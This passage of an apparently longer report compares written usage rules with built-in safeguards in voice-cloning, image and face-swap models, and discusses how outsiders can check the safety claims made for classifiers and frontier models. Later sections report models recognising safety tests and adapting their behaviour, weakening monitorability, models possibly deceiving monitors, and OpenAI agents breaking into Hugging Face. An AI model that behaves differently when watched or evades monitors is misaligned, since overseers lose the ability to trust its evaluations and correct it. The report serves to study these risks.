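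General-purpose models raise the same difficulty in every field. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug could prevent a stroke or cause dangerous bleeding, and even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the model's answer. Refusing all such questions would deprive doctors of a useful tool. Requiring a doctor to approve each answer helps only if the doctor examines it critically, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. A doctor who knows how often the model has been wrong about similar patients can better decide when to check its answers.

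People sometimes disagree about what a safe answer would be. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks how to contribute to a family argument about euthanasia for a comatose uncle. A developer can make the model refuse, present several views or favour one, but it can't resolve the disagreement through engineering. The developer can tell users which approach it chose, so that a hospice or a school can decide whether the model suits its purposes.

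## What happened when developers relied on stated limits?

Microsoft released a voice-cloning model in August 2025 with a written ban on impersonation, but withdrew the code 11 days later because people had misused it. xAI's rules prohibited pornographic images of real people, but in January 2026 its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised pictures of women and children on a huge scale before the company changed the software.

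### Microsoft's VibeVoice

VibeVoice-TTS turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech, with up to four speakers, in voices copied from samples. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 for research on long recordings such as podcasts. On the model card, Microsoft ruled out imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent", for example to make ransom calls or fool systems that identify people by voice. It also ruled out fake recordings of real events and live deepfakes on phone or video calls. The model's MIT licence doesn't forbid any of this.

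Microsoft had been more cautious with an earlier speech model, VALL-E 2. Thomas Claburn reported in The Register in March 2025 that the company had decided not to release it, because people might use it to impersonate a specific speaker or fool voice identification. In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, though its card listed much the same dangers.

On 5 September 2025, Microsoft announced in the *VibeVoice* repository that it had removed the code after finding that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't say what they had done, how many people were involved, or how it had found out. The notice is good evidence that the model card failed to prevent some misuse, but it doesn't show how much misuse there was or whom it hurt.

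The models were still available after the code was removed, and volunteers had already put a backup of the code online. Microsoft marked the larger of its two models as "Disabled" in a later version of the *VibeVoice* card but left the smaller one up. In August 2026, Hugging Face still hosted Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page and a copy of the larger model, which one user had duplicated from another user's copy.

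### The card's claims on a user's own computer

That copy of the larger model still has Microsoft's original *VibeVoice* card, which mixes descriptions of the model, rules for its users and technical measures. The table sorts the main claims and shows what effect each could have after someone downloads the model.

| Microsoft's claim | Type | Effect on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned only English and Chinese, so other languages may come out garbled | Statement | Helps anyone who reads it |
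| People could use realistic speech for impersonation, fraud or disinformation | Statement | May alert a careless user, but a fraudster already knows |
| The model is for research, and Microsoft advises against commercial use without more testing | Restriction | Depends on the user's cooperation |
| No impersonation without recorded consent | Restriction | Depends on the user's cooperation |
| No live deepfakes on calls | Restriction | Depends on the user's cooperation |
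| Every audio file includes a spoken notice that AI made it | Technical measure | Works while the user runs the original software unchanged |
| Every audio file includes an inaudible watermark | Technical measure | Works on the same condition, and only if someone checks for it |
| Microsoft logs requests to look for patterns of abuse | Technical measure | Works only if the software reports to Microsoft |

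None of the three technical measures would stop anyone from cloning a voice. Two mark the generated audio, and the third keeps a record. Microsoft required recorded consent but listed no step at which the software would prompt users for the recording.

The logging claim fits a hosted service much better than a download. Microsoft may have had in mind its online demo of the model, which the repository now lists as disabled. Even for the demo, the log would have been of limited use, because Microsoft stored the requests in hashed form. Hashing turns a text into a short code that is always the same for that text but doesn't reveal it. Microsoft could tell from a hashed log that someone had sent one script 500 times, but not that the script was a plea for bail money, unless it already had the same script to compare.

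The card of the re-uploaded copy, which Microsoft doesn't control, still includes the sentence about logging. Someone who downloads that copy could easily conclude that Microsoft is watching for abuse. A cautious company might even count the logging among its own product's protections, although nothing on the card indicates that logging happens outside Microsoft's servers.

The spoken notice is the most useful of the three measures for a victim, but only if the caller leaves it in, and a fraudster has no reason to. It therefore works best for people who would probably have disclosed the use of AI anyway, and for listeners who later hear their recordings without the original explanation.

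### A second release with a part missing

Microsoft released another speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, on 3 December 2025. It has a single speaker and begins speaking roughly 300 milliseconds after it receives text. On the model's *VibeVoice* card, Microsoft repeated the ban on impersonation almost word for word and added a ban on disabling the safeguards. It kept the spoken notice and the watermark but dropped the claim about logging.

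The most important change was to the model itself. Microsoft wrote that it had "Removed acoustic tokenizer to avoid users creating embedding on their own". An embedding here is a list of numbers that represents a voice. The tokenizer converts between sound and numbers, and users need it to turn a recording of a new voice into an embedding. The model still has to convert numbers into sound to produce speech, and the technical description gives a size only for the half of the tokenizer that does this. Microsoft therefore seems to have withheld the half that converts recordings into numbers.

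Users of the Realtime model can choose among the voices Microsoft supplies, but they can't simply give it a recording of another person. Unlike the ban on impersonation, this limit doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

Microsoft's full VibeVoice-Realtime system was good at imitating speakers, but the company withheld this ability from the public by releasing a version that couldn't take new voices. The model card includes results from a standard test of how closely generated speech matches the voice in a sample. The full system scored 0.695 for similarity, while the three other systems in the comparison scored between 0.625 and 0.662.

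Microsoft partly made up for the lost feature on 16 December by adding experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 styles of English. The model has remained popular, with more than 268,000 downloads in one month. Many developers apparently want a fast, natural voice and don't need it to sound like a specific person.

Leaving out the part protects people only from misuse of the new model. Anyone who wants to clone a voice can still use a copy of the first model, so Microsoft would have prevented more misuse by withholding the part in August.

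### Sesame's CSM-1B

On 13 March 2025, Sesame, a Californian start-up, had released a speech model with even less protection. The Decoder's *Sesame releases CSM-1B AI voice generator as open source* (2025) reported that the model could clone a voice from one minute of audio and came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to the article, Sesame's only safeguard was a set of guidelines asking people not to misuse the model.

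Unsloth's *CSM 1B* (2025), a copy of Sesame's model for people who want to train it further, reproduces Sesame's guidelines. Sesame prohibited imitating real people without their explicit consent, creating deceptive content such as fake news or fraudulent calls, and doing anything illegal or harmful. It told users that by using the model they agreed to obey the law and ethical guidelines, and added, "We are not responsible for any misuse".

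Sesame's rule on impersonation was almost the same as Microsoft's, but it didn't require anyone to record the consent. The section on misuse contained no technical measures, such as a spoken notice or a watermark. Sesame also noted that it hadn't trained the model on any specific voice, but that doesn't prevent a user from supplying one.

Unsloth kept the section on misuse when it copied the model. Hugging Face lists another 193 models that people have trained from Unsloth's copy. If those developers behave like the ones in Jewitt and colleagues' study, most of them will have dropped the restrictions.

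The Decoder argued that holding a model back no longer achieves much. OpenAI had declined to release similar technology over safety concerns, but open-source developers caught up quickly. This is a reasonable point about a determined fraudster, who needs only one capable model. It applies less to people who would clone a colleague's voice if it took five minutes but not if it took a weekend, and each easy release adds to their number. The Decoder warned of fraud but didn't report any cases involving CSM-1B.

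### Six voice-cloning services

Three days before Sesame's release, Consumer Reports had published its test of six commercial services. Unlike Sesame and Microsoft, the companies behind these services hosted their products themselves.

The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using existing recordings. This mimics a scammer who has found a video of someone's grandchild on social media. The table combines the results from NBC Miami and IT Brew.

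| Service | Requirement before cloning | Price of a custom voice |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | $5 |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | Free |

The testers got past Resemble AI's check by playing it an existing recording, but IT Brew reported that the resulting clone wasn't a "compelling" impersonation. NBC Miami included Resemble AI in its count of five services with safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports left it out of the four it criticised for failing to take basic steps. The lower count seems fairer, because a check that spoils the quality of an unauthorised clone still gives some protection.

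The strength of a company's consent check had little to do with how much it knew about its customers. According to Claburn, Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account, as did Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. If someone faked the consent statement, Descript would have had little information to trace them with.

One of the criticised companies replied that it already had other safeguards, including customer screening and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Consumer Reports tested the voice of one ordinary employee, so it couldn't have detected that block and may have underrated the company's protection against political deepfakes. But the block wouldn't help in a family-emergency scam, where the caller imitates someone who isn't famous.

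The test also measured what the products allowed, not how often people abused them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has no specific figures on voice-cloning scams, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*. Consumer Reports asked people across the country about such calls, and Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, described some of the replies to a US Senate subcommittee. One respondent said their grandfather had been sure he was talking to his grandchild. Victims usually cannot tell which program the caller used, or whether the voice was cloned at all.

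A later test compared a written rule with what the product allowed. In its *Draft Complaint* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America asked US authorities in July 2026 to investigate Speechify. The company still relied on customers ticking a box to declare that they weren't submitting the voice of a celebrity or political figure. The testers submitted a speech by Joe Biden, and Speechify cloned his voice. They then had the clone read the message from a fake Biden call that had told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary.

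Much like Descript, Speechify asked customers to read a set script aloud. According to the complaint, it accepted a recording that didn't match the script. The testers also entered the text of well-known scams, including one in which a tearful grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail, and the service read them out without a warning. Speechify's terms of service prohibited deceptive voice clones made without the speaker's consent.

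The complaint's purpose was to persuade regulators, and its claims about Speechify are allegations. But it describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If its account is accurate, Speechify was still relying on its customers' word 16 months after Consumer Reports publicly criticised it for doing so.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to The Register that people whom a company turns away can download open-source cloning software instead. She still thought it was worth pressing American companies to do better. Their websites are the easiest option for someone with no technical skill.

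### Grok's pictures of real people

People can ask Grok, which is built into the social network X, to create or edit pictures. At the start of 2026, xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Users nevertheless began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Profit's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) described realistic images of women in microscopic bikinis.

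The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. That is about 11,000 images an hour, which is roughly consistent with Nolan's (2026) report in Fortune that researchers had found thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

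Not all of these images clearly broke the written rule. A bikini picture made from a woman's work photograph may be degrading, but xAI could have argued that it wasn't pornographic. The images of children were much harder to defend. A rule that depends on one contested word is difficult to apply even for a company that wants to, and xAI also offered a "Spicy Mode" for more sexual material. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the later restrictions as an attempt to rein in that mode.

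xAI responded in stages:

- On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. The separate Grok app still made them for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- On 14 January, xAI announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These covered paying subscribers too, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.
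- In the same statement, xAI said it would block such images by location, in places where making them is illegal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* quoted this part of the announcement.
- Later, X users noticed a setting that stops Grok from modifying pictures they upload. Engadget reported that neither company had announced it.

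The subscription requirement probably reduced the number of images by reducing the number of users, and it gave xAI payment details for those who remained. But subscribers could still make the same pictures. Only the 14 January measures targeted the harmful act itself. Potential victims have to find the later setting and switch it on themselves. It also appears to cover only a person's own uploads, so it wouldn't protect someone whose photograph another user had posted.

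The new measures worked only in part. In the UK, where xAI blocked images by location, Grok refused some requests. But The Verge found that people there could still undress pictures of real women using free accounts on X's website and apps, the technology site TechSpot reported. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

The Verge's test proves that the new measures had gaps, but it can't show how many images they prevented. A reporter looking for a failure might have found one whether the block stopped 99% of attempts or 20%. Measuring the reduction would require repeating the Center's count with the same method and the same definition of a sexualised image.

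xAI hosted the model, so it could change the software for every user at once, which Microsoft couldn't do after releasing VibeVoice. A lack of control therefore doesn't explain why xAI relied on a written rule until it introduced the block, about two weeks after the surge began.

### Face-swapping projects

Volunteers who give software away have a better excuse than xAI for relying on rules. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source program that replaces one person's face with another's in videos. The project's leaders had publicly stated that they intended the program for ethical uses and would not support non-consensual ones. The project also banned anyone who even discussed sexual content from its chat server, where more than 500 people were often online at once, but the program itself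 would swap any face into any video.

The leaders had considered building in a filter for pornographic material, or a watermark. They decided against it for several reasons:

- Anyone can edit open-source code, so someone could "just rip it out again".
- If the filter annoyed people, they would move to a modified copy of the program, whose community might have no ethical rules at all.
- Some felt that forcing restrictions on users would "actively invade our user systems".
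- Their licence, the GNU General Public License, lets people use the program for any purpose. The leaders felt that this tied their hands, although they had chosen the licence themselves.

One participant disagreed with the first argument. He thought most people who want to make such videos don't care how the program works and "just want the end result", so a built-in restriction would stop many of them. It would not stop a very good programmer.

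The leaders could reply that once one good programmer removes the filter, everyone else can download the result. Later evidence partly supports them. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 programs that let people without technical skills make fake nude images within minutes. (The EU has since banned such "nudification" apps.) Open-source face-swapping projects helped make these programs possible, so some people are clearly willing to repackage the technology for others. A filter would still have given the repackagers more work and affected users who went straight to the original project.

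The leaders relied on refusing to help people make pornography, rather than on a filter. The program was hard to use, and they banned people who asked for advice on making it. A ban is a real penalty for beginners who are stuck, but it works only as long as they need help, and the leaders were trying to make the program easier to use. It also can't affect people who keep quiet about their plans, as one leader acknowledged.

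When the program crashed, it could send the leaders a report, and one of them occasionally learned from these reports that somebody had been making pornography. He tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix the software. He admitted that "you could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" them, but thought he couldn't stop such uses anyway.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faulty software from harms caused by its use. Open code is a good defence against the first kind, because anyone can inspect it and find a bug or a hidden program. It offers little defence against the second, where the software works as its developers intended. Inspecting the code of a face-swapping program, for example, doesn't reveal what people do with it at home.

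These interviews cover one community, and other projects may reason differently. All 11 participants were men, and Widder and colleagues caution that what people say in interviews may not match what they do. But Ding and Suresh found the same combination of a strict rule and an unrestricted program in FaceSwap, a popular GitHub project that had a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content and no real technical barrier to making it.

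Ding and Suresh also point out that labels do little to prevent this kind of harm. Many of the fake nude images have a watermark or caption marking them as fake, and they still humiliate the person they depict. A spoken notice like VibeVoice's can defeat a ransom call because the fraud depends on deceiving the listener. Sexual images can cause harm without deceiving anyone, so a safeguard has to prevent people from making them.

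Some of Widder and colleagues' participants weren't very worried, because convincing fakes took so much effort that few people would bother. That protection is disappearing. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026) proposes a way to train face-swapping models that would remove the over-smoothed skin by which viewers often recognise a fake. Its ethics statement acknowledges that this increases the developers' obligations, and would require watermarks and consent from everyone depicted. The proposal builds on DreamID-V, a recent face-swapping release whose users must click to accept a licence that bans malicious uses and requires explicit consent from identifiable people. Having clicked, users can less easily claim they didn't know the rule, but the developers still rely on their word that they have consent.

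### Why these cases can't show that rules are useless

Most of these cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong. If a student decides not to clone a lecturer's voice after reading VibeVoice's card, that decision goes unreported.

Microsoft's experience shows that a written rule is not sufficient for a voice-cloning model, but the rule may still have prevented a great deal of misuse. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people consider misusing a model and its card deters 900 of them, the other 100 are still more than enough to cause a scandal and a withdrawal. From the outside, this could look the same as a case where the card deterred no one.

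None of these cases compares otherwise similar releases with and without a document. Microsoft's two speech models had cards with the same ban on impersonation, but differed in size, number of speakers and available voices. If people misused the second model less, the missing component would be the most likely reason, but other differences could have contributed.

Grok offers a better comparison because xAI changed the software within days while the service otherwise stayed much the same. But even a careful count before and after 14 January could overstate the block's effect, since regulators' threats of action and newspaper coverage may also have put some users off. The comparison also couldn't show how many images xAI's policy had prevented, because that policy was already in force when the surge began.

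Microsoft and xAI both had private information about how people were using their products, and neither responded only by rewriting its rules. Microsoft lengthened its list of forbidden uses for the December model, but it also removed the part that made cloning easy.

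## How can an outsider check a safeguard that a company describes?

An outsider can rarely rerun a company's safety tests, so checking a safeguard usually means judging whether the published results support the company's conclusion. This is manageable for a single classifier with measured error rates but much harder for a frontier model, because the company picks the tests and may withhold the evidence, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

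### A classifier with published error rates

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. It was the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and had connected the classifier to its own review tool, so it is also a partner of OpenAI's.

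Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. That method can't find a new image, so some platforms also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software flags the image, usually for a human to review.

Two measures describe how well this works. Each is one minus an error rate that Mitchell and colleagues reported for their smile detector.

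- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are abusive (one minus the false discovery rate).
- Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags (one minus the false negative rate).

Low precision wastes reviewers' time and puts innocent people under suspicion, while low recall leaves abuse undiscovered. A platform that lowers its threshold for flagging images will find more abusive ones, but it will usually flag more innocent ones too.

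Precision also depends on how common abusive images are. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision can differ greatly between a test and real traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Its precision is about 99% in a test set with equal numbers of each, but below 1% on a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive. Its recall is 85% in both cases. For the same reason, a filter for rare harmful requests can block mostly harmless ones.

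OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find about 200 abusive images. The article also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this is the same result, since 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9.

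This would save reviewers a lot of work, but it only compares the new classifier with the old one. If both miss half of all abusive images, they still find the same number.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of different kinds:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision, but only for the images the classifier was surest about.
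- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, but for one category.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier.

### Whose abuse the classifier misses

OpenAI broke the results down by age, race and sex, as Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had recommended for model cards in 2018. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which Mitchell co-wrote, drew attention to the most worrying result. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups on the card.

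The gap looks even larger when measured by missed images. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, the classifier would miss 387 of those tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 in the other groups. An abusive image tagged as Black is therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected.

A platform can use these figures to estimate how well the classifier would work for its own users. If recall is 61% for abusive images of Black children and 87% for all others, overall recall is about 84% on a platform where a tenth of the abusive images show Black children. Where four-fifths do, as might be the case for a service used mainly in West Africa, overall recall is about 66%, and a single average on the card would have badly misled that platform.

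The platform then has several imperfect options. It could lower the threshold for every image and hire more reviewers to handle the extra false alarms. It could also give more weight to user reports, or add a second classifier trained on different images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the UK's Child Abuse Image Database to perform differently. But the platform can't easily lower the threshold for Black children alone, because its software would first have to guess each child's race. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance.

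Platforms can also use the card to learn the classifier's limits. ROOST reports that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, so a platform shouldn't treat an unflagged image of a toddler as safe. OpenAI also hadn't tested the classifier on video.

The published results don't show why recall is so much lower for one group. The training data might have included too few images of Black children, for example, or the classifier might do worse on dark or blurred pictures that were more common in that group. Those problems need different solutions, and Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also caution that the test images may not resemble real uploads. Nobody can say whether rival classifiers are fairer, because their developers haven't published model cards.

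Outsiders can't simply repeat the test, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on access-controlled data with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material. For an independent comparison, an organisation with lawful access to the images would need to run several companies' classifiers on the same set. According to ROOST, OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks of this kind in its card, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of detection tools.

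For now, readers have to rely on OpenAI's figures. The reported racial disparity is among the more believable, because a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look unfair.

### From test results to a claim about risk

A classifier's card describes one component. The system card for a frontier model usually has to support a much broader conclusion, that the risk of deploying the model is acceptable. The argument normally runs through these steps:

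1. A threat model describes how the model could cause serious harm.
2. Capability tests measure whether it has the skills to do so.
3. Behavioural tests measure whether it would attempt the harm or help someone else with it.
4. Safeguard tests measure whether filters, monitoring or other protections would stop it.
5. The company judges how much risk remains.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August separately from its system cards, lays out such an argument in unusual detail. Its chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately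 bad training processes, an analysis of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It also claims that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

The numbering helps a critic find the weakest step, but the critic still has to combine the steps into an overall judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 40% chance that the protections would then fail. The combined risk is 0.8%. If the behavioural tests were less informative than the company thought and the first figure should have been 10%, the risk is 4%. The two failures may also have a common cause, since a model that can deceive testers may be good at deceiving monitors, so the 40% may be too low as well.

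The company chooses the tests on which these estimates depend. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about the danger of AI taking over AI research. Some of the evidence came from a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

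A company can also train a model to do well on the tests it reports. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this makes good scores on alignment benchmarks hard to interpret. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also thinks most companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove.

### Evidence that the public can't see

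Anthropic's August report also shows how much can depend on what a company leaves out. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches if it sees, or expects to see, AI make overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold is an early warning, since faster progress leaves less time to test models and build safeguards.

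Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the company was well short of the threshold.

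METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published this review on 5 November alongside a longer investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Even with this access, METR couldn't freely examine Anthropic's internal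 systems or unreleased models.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in the report that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern about safety as well as competition. But a company could give the same explanation for removing something embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell whether it was true.

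METR had negotiated a partial remedy. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they can't learn from a company's own report unless the company tells them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing a good deal of alarming information in August, but only on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

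Outsiders can still reach their own conclusions from a redacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public version of METR's report with Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had already crossed the threshold, without having worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted text. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

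### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is supposed to predict what a model will do in real use, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

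The 96% figure makes a clean result much less reassuring, although it doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested or changed its behaviour. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test scenarios without misbehaving. If all of them are realistic, a standard calculation puts the true rate of misbehaviour in such situations below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test, and a sceptical reader counts only the other 40, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%.

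Even that may be too generous, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it in the reasoning that testers read. The 40 scenarios may also be unusual, perhaps because they gave the model little opportunity to misbehave.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often recognise tests too. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test, so developers can try to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

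Anthropic's August report lists, among the limitations of its argument, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, because the situations are genuine. A second AI model commonly reviews the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected.

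This difficulty affects some safeguards more than others. OpenAI's image classifier scores one picture at a time and has no plans that it could hide from a tester. Its results may not carry over to a platform with different pictures, but testers can check that by collecting better samples. When a company's safety argument depends on how a capable model behaves, a larger sample of tests won't help if the model detects that each one is a test.

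### Four ways to make the claims easier to check

| Remedy | What it can verify | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Whether a report describes its tests fully enough for readers to judge them | STREAM came with worked examples and a template |
| Machine-readable policy card | Whether an agent's written rules are complete and consistent | Only in its author's own examples |
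| Safety case | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated claims and evidence | Anthropic's risk reports come close |
| Outside review with internal access | Whether private evidence supports the company's claims | Yes, including a pilot with four companies |

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, which researchers proposed in 2025. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded the test, and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. They also include a comparison, such as how well human experts do on the same questions. A model's score of 40% might be reassuring if experts average 80%, but alarming if they average 30%. A developer could follow the standard fully and still choose an easy test, but readers would have a better chance of noticing.

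A policy card covers what an AI agent may do once an organisation has deployed it. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing the rules in a format that software can read. Each rule specifies who is requesting an action, what the action is, which resource it affects and under what conditions. It also specifies whether the software should allow the action, deny it or refer it to a human. A bank could let its agent look up a balance but require a person to approve any transfer above a certain amount. Exceptions need a named approver and an expiry date. The card also specifies what the system must log and which failures trigger an audit.

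A program then checks the card for mistakes. It rejects a card that lacks a required section, expires before it takes effect, or has the organisation delete logs before the next scheduled review. But the program can't check whether the rules are sensible. A card that allowed the agent to transfer any amount would pass if its author had filled in everything correctly.

A policy card becomes part of a built-in safeguard if the organisation connects it to separate software that compares every action the agent takes with the card and blocks the forbidden ones. An auditor can then check the log for violations. If the agent merely reads the card, the card is one more written instruction that the agent might misinterpret or fail to follow. Mavračić's examples from finance, healthcare and defence demonstrate the format but not its effect on real agents.

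A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's numbered claims have a similar form. The main benefit is that a reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which is more useful to the company than a general complaint. Cotra doubts that the science is ready for outsiders to verify such arguments, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A tidy argument could give a false impression of certainty. Cotra would rather see companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence first.

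Outside review has the longest record of the four, though reviewers' access has varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the company knew with what it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, was also based on an unredacted report and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, in a pilot study of risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

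Other reviews have been less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they saw only Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether its reasoning made sense, but couldn't check the data behind it. Anthropic could also redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

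An unused veto still matters, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked a review or a reviewer has softened one to avoid a block. METR's critical reviews in May and November are some evidence that Anthropic tolerates unwelcome findings. But METR depends on the companies' cooperation, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Cotra argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see whether the reviewers had been too lenient. METR tried to do this in August 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It described its methods in an appendix but didn't release its prompts or code, so readers can evaluate its reasoning but not fully repeat its analysis.

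## Do law and safety engineering accept a warning in place of a safeguard?

Safety engineers accept a warning only for the risk that remains after improving the design and adding guards, and US product liability law mostly follows the same order. AI law is less consistent. California and New York mainly require documents from developers of advanced models. The EU also requires safeguards for the most powerful models and, since 2 December 2026, for any AI system that could foreseeably make fake nude images of real people.

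### Design, then guard, then warn

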